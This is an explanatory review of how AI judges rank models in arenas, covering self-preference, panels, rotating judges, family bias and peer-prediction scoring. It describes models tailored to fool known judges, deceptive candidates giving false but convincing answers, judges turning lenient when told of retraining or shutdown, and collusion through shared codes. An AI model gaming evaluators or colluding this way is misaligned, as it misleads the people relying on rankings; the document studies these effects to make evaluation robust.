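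A judge can still favour its own style after the labels are removed. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the author by having a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts, and each answer included a short explanation. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could look at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right. Mistral Small picked the right answer in 26.8% of these cases before the change and 33.5% after it. For GPT-OSS 20B, the figures were 28.3% and 31.4%. The judges also recognised their own answers slightly less often. Human annotators made 2,500 comparisons and found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers.

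Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise, having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. But the judges then became more likely to recognise their own answers and to choose them when they were wrong. With the difference in style gone, they apparently judged by content and picked the answer they agreed with, which no disguise can prevent without changing what the answers say.

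In the earlier studies of self-preference and preference leakage, having another model rewrite the answers worked better, reducing the bias by about half or more. But an arena that rewrote every answer would erase differences in style that users care about, and might add errors. Swapping two words does less damage, but Mahbub and Feng tested it only on the judge's own answer, and an arena could hardly edit one candidate's answers and not the other's. Mahbub and Feng also recommend the simpler remedy of never letting a model judge its own answers.

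### Hiding the stakes from the judge

A judge may also respond to what its verdict will be used for. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight judges whether 1,520 fixed answers, ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous, were safe. In some runs, they told the judge in its instructions that models with low scores would be retrained or permanently shut down, or that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users. The experiment produced 18,240 verdicts.

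In the case the researchers highlight, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful answers as unsafe when its instructions mentioned no consequences, and 23.3% when it was told that high scores would lead to wide deployment. This is odd, because the prospect of wide deployment should make a judge more careful.

The study's summary reports an average shift towards leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the consequence, but its detailed results for the same two safety benchmarks average only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Across the 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, type of answer and consequence, verdicts became more lenient in 46, became stricter in 16 and did not change in 10. The shift seems real for these judges, but it is small and uneven.

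Gupta and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 never mentioned the consequences in its reasoning. They checked by searching for keywords, including ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". The search may have failed, because it would be strange if none of 4,560 pieces of reasoning, many of them about harmful content, contained any of these words.

In an arena, leniency cancels out if the judge applies it equally to both answers. But the shifts were largest for ambiguous answers, so knowing the stakes could still affect how the judge compares an ambiguous answer with a clear one. The organiser can avoid this by telling the judge nothing about rankings, releases or retraining.

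### Panels

Even with these precautions, every verdict still depends on one judge's preferences. Using a panel should let the judges' different preferences cancel out, and some evidence supports this. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a mixed panel of smaller models outperformed one large judge for as little as a seventh of the cost. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that bias fell with each added judge, up to five, and that adding the second judge helped most.

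Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often judges contradicted themselves, either by changing their verdict when two answers swapped places or by making choices among six answers that did not form a consistent order. A panel of three strong models contradicted itself 2% to 7% less often than its best member, and a panel of three weaker models did so 2% to 15% less often than its best member. Having copies of one model debate the verdict in different roles usually made the verdicts less consistent.

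Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, explains why large panels add so little. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The judges often made the same mistakes, so their votes were worth fewer than nine independent ones:

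effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 / 4.128, or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/φ, about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. But an organiser without an answer key can't tell which judge is best, and the panel did about 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random, since the nine averaged about 67.5% on their own. Feng and colleagues measured consistency, which a panel can improve without becoming more accurate.

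Asking one judge several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking the majority of five votes instead of one raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Random draws

None of these studies tested a panel against candidates that had adapted to one of its judges. What matters then is how much of the candidate's advantage carries over to the other judges. Suppose that tuning to one judge raises a candidate's score with that judge by g, and that a share t of this gain carries over to every other judge. If the arena draws one of K judges at random for each comparison, the judge used in tuning comes up 1/K of the time. The expected gain is

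g × (1/K + t × (1 − 1/K))

With a gain of ten points and five judges, the candidate keeps 10 × (0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 3.6 points if a fifth of the gain carries over to the other four judges, and 10 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 8.4 points if four fifths does.

| Judges in the pool (K) | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
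| 10 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| No limit | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

Adding a second judge removes half of the gain that a pool of any size could remove. The part that all judges share, g × t, always remains. In the tuning experiment by Alazraki and colleagues, held-out judges showed 48% to 77% of the original gain on MT-Bench. At those rates, a pool of five would leave between 5.8 and 8.2 of the ten points. Averaging all five judges' scores on every comparison would leave the same expected gain with less noise, but would require five times as many judgments.

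The formula also assumes that the developer tuned the candidate to a single judge. A developer who knows the pool can train on the average score of all its members, and random draws then offer little protection. Mixing judges also cannot remove a preference that all of them share. Peer prediction tries to avoid this problem by scoring an answer on how well it predicts other answers. Drawing judges at random is still an untested proposal.

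### Judges from other families

An arena can at least exclude judges related to a candidate. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such judges favour related models in four open-weight model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own answers.

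The natural way to look for favouritism is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure Yi's judge seemed fair, since it gave Yi's answers a win rate of 49.7%, with ties counted as half a win. But Yi was the weakest of the four families, and the other judges gave it only 42.1%. Awuni and colleagues therefore keep the candidate fixed and compare the judges:

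same-family lift = win rate from the family's own judge − average win rate from the other judges

The same-family lift was 7.6 points for Yi. It was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Adjusting for human judgments of quality did not reduce it. Judges also found text from their own family about twice as predictable, token by token, and adjusting for this reduced the lift by 61%. Judges may therefore favour their own family's text partly because it is familiar, though the analysis can't prove this.

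On the Arena's scale, the average lift would add about 47 points to a candidate's score if all its judges came from its own family. A panel with one judge from each of the four families roughly evens this out, because each candidate has one judge from its own family. A candidate from a fifth family would have none and, if the lift stayed the same, would end up about 12 points behind an equally good rival, which could drop it several places in a close ranking.

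These judges, all models from 2024, changed their verdicts in 55.4% of cases when the answers swapped places. The researchers counted those cases as ties, which may hide some of the favouritism. Newer, more consistent judges could show a larger or smaller lift.

Excluding judges by developer does not help when a candidate learned from another developer's model, directly or through an intermediate one. Judges from different developers can also make very similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

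*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes correcting a judge instead of excluding it. The method treats favouritism as overconfidence. If a judge estimates a 70% chance that people will prefer answers from related models, but people prefer them only 60% of the time, the correction lowers the judge's estimates for that group of answers. It handles many such groups at once. On several benchmarks, it reduced the biases and made the judges better at predicting human preferences. But a correction fitted to past answers may stop working once candidates change how they write, so an arena would have to keep collecting human votes to update it.

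### Secret and rotating judges

Developers who know the judge in advance can tailor an entry to it. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes such a case from a 2024 evaluation of systems that search for documents and use them to answer questions. One team built an entry to show that the publicly known automatic judge could be manipulated. The entry came fifth in the automatic ranking and 28th when people assessed the results.

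A secret judge would have been harder to target. But Balog and colleagues also recommend that researchers report the exact model, prompt and settings of their judge, so that others can repeat the evaluation. If the judge is secret, outsiders can't do this or check whether the organiser chose a judge that happens to favour a paying customer.

As a compromise, the organiser could rotate judges, using each for a month and then publishing all its details. To show that it didn't choose a judge after seeing the results, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the details at the start of the month. A hash is a short code that in practice reveals nothing about the details but lets anyone check later that they haven't changed. This scheme is also untested, and it would not remove the gains that carry over from one judge to the next.

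Rotation makes ratings from different months harder to compare, since a candidate may rise or fall only because the judge has changed. Keeping the same rubric does not solve this. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a judge's scores on the five criteria of a rubric explained its overall verdicts on Arena-Hard-Auto. For GPT-4o-mini, 26% of the variation in the verdicts was unexplained. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the unexplained share was about 71% with reasoning and up to 90.5% without. Two judges with the same written criteria can therefore reward different things. Converting the verdicts to Elo-style ratings produced a stable ranking that hid the problem.

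An organiser can measure the effect of changing judges by having the old and new judges compare the same stored answers. It should repeat this test even if it never changes the judge, because Feuer and colleagues warn that a judge's behaviour can drift over time.

### Human checks

Several AI judges can agree with one another but disagree with people. Balog and colleagues tested this on search results. They compared an ideal ordering of the documents, based on human ratings of relevance, with an ordering by Gemini 1.5 Flash, using a standard score that runs from 0 to 1. By the human ratings, the ideal ordering scored 0.892 and Flash's scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the ideal ordering scored 0.864 and Flash's scored 0.947. Two other Gemini judges also scored Flash's ordering above the ideal one.

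The researchers built the ideal ordering from the human ratings, so it was certain to win by those ratings. Some of the reversal may also reflect honest disagreement about which documents are relevant. But rotating among these three judges would not have revealed that people saw the results differently.

Human verdicts are not very consistent either. Feng and colleagues gave each pair of answers to two different people in opposite orders. The two verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of varied ability, and for 33.2% when one model had written both. Gemini 2.5 Pro conflicted with itself on 7.2% and 25.0% of pairs, respectively. Gemini is not necessarily the better judge, because the human figures include disagreement between two people and a judge can be consistent but biased.

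The researchers estimate that having people make 19,500 judgments would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days of reading, while an inexpensive AI judge could finish in under an hour for less than $7. At about $4.20 per judgment, 400 human comparisons would cost around $1,700 and measure a candidate's win rate to within five percentage points. An arena could afford this for a few leading candidates each month. These comparisons would reveal a large gap between human and AI verdicts, but not a gap of one or two points.

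### A protocol for an arena with AI judges

The protocol below combines these designs for an imaginary arena that compares 20 candidates on 500 new prompts each month. Evidence supports some of its parts, but the protocol as a whole is an untested proposal.

1. The organiser collects all the answers before drawing any judges. The candidates' prompts contain only the users' questions and do not mention a judge, a rubric or a ranking. Nobody has measured how much this changes the results of a working arena.
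2. The organiser chooses six judges from six developers, and two reserve judges from two others. It publishes a hash of the judges' versions, prompts and settings at the start of the month, and the details themselves at the end. This step is untested.
3. For each comparison, the organiser draws one judge at random, leaving out any from either candidate's developer. At least four judges are always available. The results on same-family lift support the exclusion, but the random draw is untested.
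4. The judge sees the two answers in both orders, without the candidates' names or any mention of the stakes, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. Swapping the order and hiding the names have the best support of anything in the protocol. Each judge also writes its criteria for a question once and applies them to every pair, which reduced inconsistency by 11% to 16% in tests by Feng and colleagues.
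5. The reserve judges repeat a tenth of the comparisons. If a candidate wins 60% of these comparisons with the regular judges but only 52% with the reserve judges, it may have adapted to the regular ones. Earlier results with held-out judges support this check, though a candidate that passes may still be exploiting tastes that all the judges share.
6. People judge 400 comparisons for each of the top five candidates and for any candidate that did much worse with the reserve judges. Balog and colleagues recommend human checks on a representative sample, but the number 400 is only a compromise between cost and precision.
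7. The organiser publishes the ratings with error intervals, the results for each judge and the share of verdicts that changed with the order. It also applies style control and discloses how many private variants each developer tested.

The 20 candidates form 190 pairs, so judging each pair on 500 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, takes 190,000 verdicts. This would cost about $70 with the cheap judge in the estimate above, and many times more with the strongest models. Each candidate takes part in 9,500 comparisons, enough to estimate its rating to within about seven points if we treat the comparisons as independent. The check with reserve judges covers 950 of each candidate's comparisons and measures its win rate to within about three percentage points.

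Outside the ranked comparisons, the organiser should test how each new candidate responds to judge names, with the false-name control that Choi and colleagues' experiment lacked. The candidate answers four versions of each of 1,000 prompts. Two versions say only that an AI model will judge the answer, one names judge A, and one names judge B. All four list the same criteria. Both judges then compare each named-judge answer with an unnamed-judge answer, and the two unnamed-judge answers with each other. With each pair shown in both orders, this takes 12,000 verdicts.

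Suppose the win rates against an unnamed answer are as follows:

| Answer written for | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 58% | 54% |
| Judge B | 55% | 57% |
| Unnamed judge (second answer) | 50% | 50% |

Answers written for the correct judge win 57.5% of the time on average, and those written for the wrong judge win 54.5%. Naming any model therefore adds 4.5 points to the win rate, and naming the correct one adds another three. The third row should stay near 50%, and a clear departure would suggest a fault in the test. With 1,000 prompts, the three-point difference has a margin of error of about three points. Reducing that margin to two points would take about 2,400 prompts.

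No one has yet used such a test as a routine check, and a candidate can pass it while still tailoring its answers to a judge. If training has already led a candidate to write every answer to suit judge A, its gain from seeing A's name will be close to zero, and the organiser will have to rely on the reserve judges and the human comparisons to notice the problem.

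## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Hiding or rotating judges makes their preferences harder to learn, but a candidate that does learn them still benefits. In peer prediction, the judge estimates how well each answer predicts what other models wrote in reply to the same prompt, instead of picking the answer it prefers. This is meant to leave a candidate with little to gain from knowing exactly who is judging.

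### Surveys without checkable answers

Nobody can check whether a diner enjoyed a meal, so the people running a survey can't pay only for true answers. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) trace the solution to Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum of 2004 and to a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser, who proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answers predict someone else's.

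Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers differs from paying people to agree. Suppose 20% of diners dislike a restaurant. Because tastes overlap, the chance that the next diner disliked it is 40% if the previous diner did, and 15% if the previous diner liked it. If the survey pays diners for matching the next diner's answer, someone who disliked the restaurant has a better chance of being paid by lying, because the next diner will have liked it 60% of the time.

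Peer prediction starts from a forecast instead. The forecaster puts the chance that the next diner disliked the restaurant at 20%, then changes it to 40% after reading "disliked" or 15% after reading "liked". The payment is the change in the logarithm of the probability given to what the next diner actually says. For the unhappy diner, the average payments are:

- truth: 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.20) + 0.6 × ln(0.60/0.80) = 0.10
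- lie: 0.4 × ln(0.15/0.20) + 0.6 × ln(0.85/0.80) = −0.08

A rule under which honesty is the best strategy is called incentive compatible. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, write the condition as

u_i(c_i, c_−i) ≥ u_i(r_i, c_−i)

where u_i is participant i's payoff, c_i is what the participant really thinks, r_i is any report it might give, and c_−i stands for the honest reports of everyone else. In words, nobody gains by lying while the others tell the truth. Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which rewarded one model for writing answers and another for agreeing with them, fails this condition. The second model can earn more by endorsing an answer that it considers wrong.

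### The January 2026 algorithm

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several candidates answer the same question. For each pair, a judge model estimates the probability of one candidate's answer, A_t, with and without seeing the other candidate's answer, A_s. The candidate that wrote A_s earns

score = log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t)

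If A_s raises the probability of A_t from 0.2 to 0.5, the candidate that wrote A_s scores ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. An answer that carries no information leaves the probability at 0.2 and scores zero. A misleading answer that lowers it to 0.1 scores about -0.69. Each candidate's answers serve both as predictors and as targets, and its total score is the sum over all pairs and judges.

Any specific answer of several hundred words has a probability far below 0.2, but a language model can still do the calculation because it assigns a probability to each successive piece of text. Qiu and colleagues show the judge three earlier questions with answers by two students, Alice and Bob, followed by a new question with Alice's answer. They then feed in Bob's real answer and record the probability the judge assigns to it. They repeat the process with Alice left out.

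### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that candidates and judges share a prior, meaning they hold the same beliefs about which answers are likely and which tend to occur together. Each candidate privately holds an answer and can either report it or replace it with something that depends only on that answer. The judges earn a separate reward for accurate probabilities. Under these assumptions, honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so nobody can expect to gain by changing only their own strategy, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected reward.

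The proof relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one answer helps predict another. When everyone is honest, the average score equals this quantity. Rewriting an answer without learning anything new cannot increase its mutual information with someone else's answer, so a candidate who knew the judge's name and the scoring rule would still do best by answering honestly.

Honesty here means reporting what the candidate believes, which may be false. Honesty is also not the only strategy that earns the maximum score. If every candidate swapped "true" and "false" in all its answers, the answers would predict one another just as well.

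Because real models have different beliefs, the second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes that the priors of candidates and judges are independent draws from one population and differ by a limited amount. Honesty is then approximately the best strategy if the numbers of judges, m, and candidates, n, satisfy

m, n ≥ 16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

I₀ limits how closely two answers can be linked, and L₀ limits how far participants' estimates can differ. |A| is the number of possible answers, ε is the most that anyone can expect to gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 judges and as many candidates. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires 1.6 million of each. The experiments used far fewer, so the guarantee does not cover them and their results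 are separate evidence.

Mutual information is symmetric, which also causes a problem for arena-style comparisons. If A_s makes A_t 2.5 times as likely, Bayes' rule implies that A_t makes A_s 2.5 times as likely, so both candidates score 0.92. With only two candidates, a judge with fully consistent probabilities would score every comparison as a tie. Qiu and colleagues found that the method could still often separate an honest candidate from a deceptive one, but the theorems don't explain this, so it must come from something else, such as inconsistencies in the judge's estimates. In an arena, it would be better to score each candidate against a pool of other answers.

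### Results against ordinary AI judges

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. In the main test, the candidates were copies of the same model, some told to answer honestly and others told to give false but convincing answers. The candidate models had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the judges had between 135 million and 7 billion. For comparison, the same judges rated each answer from 1 to 10.

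When deceptive candidates were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the ordinary ratings were worse than random guessing at identifying the honest answers. Peer prediction still worked when the candidates were more than 100 times the judge's size, and it improved as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can't work out the solution and so depends heavily on the answer it has just read, which helps it a lot if honest and hurts it a lot if misleading.

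A separate test measured how well the scores matched the correctness of answers from candidates with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlations:

| Judge's parameters | Peer prediction | Ordinary AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

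Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but the change of sign matters because it means that peer prediction tended to favour wrong answers with the largest judge. A judge's size doesn't reliably predict how well the method works, though. When the researchers paired single judges with single candidate models, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pair, and the 81% came from a judge several times larger than the candidate. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing possible judges on a few questions with known answers and keeping the best.

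The scores also worked as a training signal. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers in which one answer had a high peer-prediction score and the other a low one. The model regained most of its lost accuracy when the scores came from a judge with only 135 million parameters. It regained less when trained on ordinary ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

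### Asking whether two answers have the same source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, developed a version that needs no probabilities from the judge. A language model reads two answers and decides whether they respond to the same source, such as the same news article. Some pairs really do, while others combine answers from different tasks. The mutual-information score is

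score = share of real pairs recognised + share of mixed pairs rejected − 1

A judge that recognises 80% of the real pairs and rejects 90% of the mixed ones gives a score of 0.7. A vague answer that would fit any article looks the same in both kinds of pair and scores zero. As in the 2026 algorithm, a candidate that only reworks information it already has cannot increase the true mutual information, but it can still raise the lower estimate that the judge's decisions give.

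The experiments covered ten collections of translations, summaries and peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers under about 30 sets of instructions, some for faithful work and others for distortion or minimal effort. It also answered the same-source question and acted as an ordinary judge, so differences between the two methods come mostly from the question the model was asked.

The researchers then altered the summaries of a set of Reddit stories. The table shows how well each method distinguished pairs of faithful summaries from pairs with one bad summary. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

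| Manipulation | Same-source question | AI judge with the original story | AI judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.66 | not reported |
| Altered capital letters | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Added formatting tags | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Fixed padding | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Inserted markers | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The same-source question was the most robust, but all four manipulations raised its scores, by 0.03 to 0.11. The researchers can therefore claim that it kept separating good summaries from bad ones, but not that its scores are impossible to inflate.

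In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on seven datasets. They tested manipulations that add no information, such as rephrasing an answer, appending empty sentences or exaggerating its opinions, and degradations that remove information. Their new method splits a reference answer into single statements and measures the share that the candidate's answer supports. It then subtracts the share of statements from an unrelated task that the same answer supports. An answer that supports six of ten relevant statements and one of ten unrelated ones scores 0.5.

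| Scoring method | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations it failed to penalise (of 37) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as ordinary judge | 19 | 5 | 0.26 to 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as ordinary judge | 20 | 5 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| Logarithmic score, Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 5 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Same-source question, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 15 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
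| Statement by statement, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears three times with very different results, so the gain in robustness comes from the method, not from a better model. Only a statistically significant rise counted as a failure, so a noisy or insensitive score could easily get a zero. The same-source question missed 15 degradations, which suggests that it is fairly insensitive. The statement-by-statement method missed only three, so its zero is stronger evidence of robustness. Ordinary judges still matched human ratings better, so an arena meant to reflect users' preferences would lose some of that match by switching.

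### Candidates that make the same mistakes

Peer prediction works best when the candidates' answers are correlated only through the truth, but language models also make correlated mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agree with each other more when both are wrong.

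Suppose most candidates repeat a popular misconception. Reading one of their answers might raise the judge's probability for the next one from 0.2 to 0.5, which gives the answer a score of 0.92. A lone correct answer might lower that probability to 0.1 and score −0.69.

Qiu and colleagues reply that a well-informed candidate can help the judge predict others' mistakes, much as someone who has solved a tricky problem can guess where others will go wrong. They also tested the method on candidates from different model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive candidates, and it still worked. This is good evidence that the method does more than reward similarity to an honest majority. But the deceptive candidates were told to invent false answers, and invented answers may vary more than answers based on a misconception that many models learned from the same data.

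In mathematics, agreement among models seems to be a fairly good sign that an answer is correct. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a related score to train three small models on their own answers without an answer key. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three tests.

Using human-written answers as references would weaken the link between shared mistakes and high scores, so the 2024 method of Xu and colleagues uses human peer reviews. They warn that if GPT-4o wrote every reference review, the method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score, which would resemble preference leakage.

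### Candidates that collude

The theorems cover a candidate that deviates alone, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs further research. In one of their tests with a 7-billion-parameter judge, deceptive candidates scored higher than honest ones when two or three of the four were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter judge, the honest candidates stayed ahead when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The deceptive candidates had the same instructions but could not coordinate, so deliberate collusion could do more damage.

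Agents can also end up in something like collusion without agreeing to it. In *PROVE* (2026), an agent earns 10 points for a correct verdict on another agent's work. If the work is right 90% of the time, accepting it without evidence earns 9 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.

Mutual-information scoring removes the incentive to always give the same verdict, because a verdict that never changes can't help predict other answers. The design by Chen and colleagues, for example, scores a panel of judges instead of the candidates. It counts how often two judges give each combination of "correct" and "incorrect" in a two-by-two table, and bases their reward on the table's determinant, ad − bc. A judge that always answers "correct" leaves one row empty, so the determinant is zero.

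A shared code is harder to stop. Candidates could end each answer with a short string computed from the question, and their answers would then predict one another without being more useful. Robertson and Koyejo tested inserted markers of this kind, derived from the content, and these produced the largest rise in the same-source score, 0.11.

### Informative answers and good answers

An answer can predict other answers well and still be bad. Robertson and Koyejo scored news summaries that added an invented conspiracy theory at 0.62, close to the 0.64 for summaries written by people, because the invented material did not hide which article the summary was about. Low-effort peer reviews scored 0.89, higher than the 0.82 for real human reviews. A candidate could also pad its answer with every detail that others might mention. Robertson and Koyejo did not test this, but they acknowledge that it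 could raise scores while making answers worse for people.

The method is poorly suited to much of what people ask chatbots. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. If someone asks for a poem, the most original one is probably the least useful for predicting the others. Users also care about tone, but peer prediction rewards a pleasant tone only if it helps the judge predict what other models wrote. Robertson and Koyejo therefore advise combining their score with expert judgment in each field rather than using it alone to rank models.

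### Exploiting the judge's estimates

The guarantees apply to true mutual information, but a real score depends on a language model's estimate of it. Xu and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that if the estimate is never off by more than ε on average, a manipulation can raise the expected score by up to 2ε. With an ε of 0.1, an answer with nothing new in it could gain up to 0.2. The error may be much larger for strange text, and the null model's strange text had already greatly swayed an ordinary judge.

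The logarithmic score failed seven of the 30 manipulation tests. In one of the seven, another model rephrased and reorganised academic reviews, and the score rose slightly, so presentation still affected it. All the tests used fixed manipulations, and Xu and colleagues recommend adding an adversary that searches for ways to raise the score, as a candidate in training would.

Qiu and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a lie tailored to one judge stops working when many different judges contribute to the score. In their experiments, larger groups of judges tended to beat their best single member, at least when smaller judges got more weight. But any weakness that all the judges share would remain, as with ordinary panels. None of these studies told candidates which model would judge them, so how much knowing the judge's name helps a candidate under peer prediction remains unmeasured.

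### Use in rankings

No public arena appears to rank models this way. The closest thing to a working leaderboard is GRE-bench, which Xu and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper. It scores models on how much their reviews of research papers reveal about human reviews of the same papers. Larger models usually scored higher within each family. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter one barely changed the ranking (correlation of 0.93).

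*Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) showed that the same-source method could reproduce the full ranking of 30 agent configurations almost exactly from a third of the possible scores, with a rank correlation of 0.97. When another model replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.87, so the choice of judge made some difference.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that an organiser could turn peer-prediction scores into Elo-style ratings, but they have not built such a ranking. They estimate that scoring two 8-billion-parameter candidates on their 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 hours of GPU time, compared with 10 to 30 hours for an ordinary AI judge to rate one such candidate.
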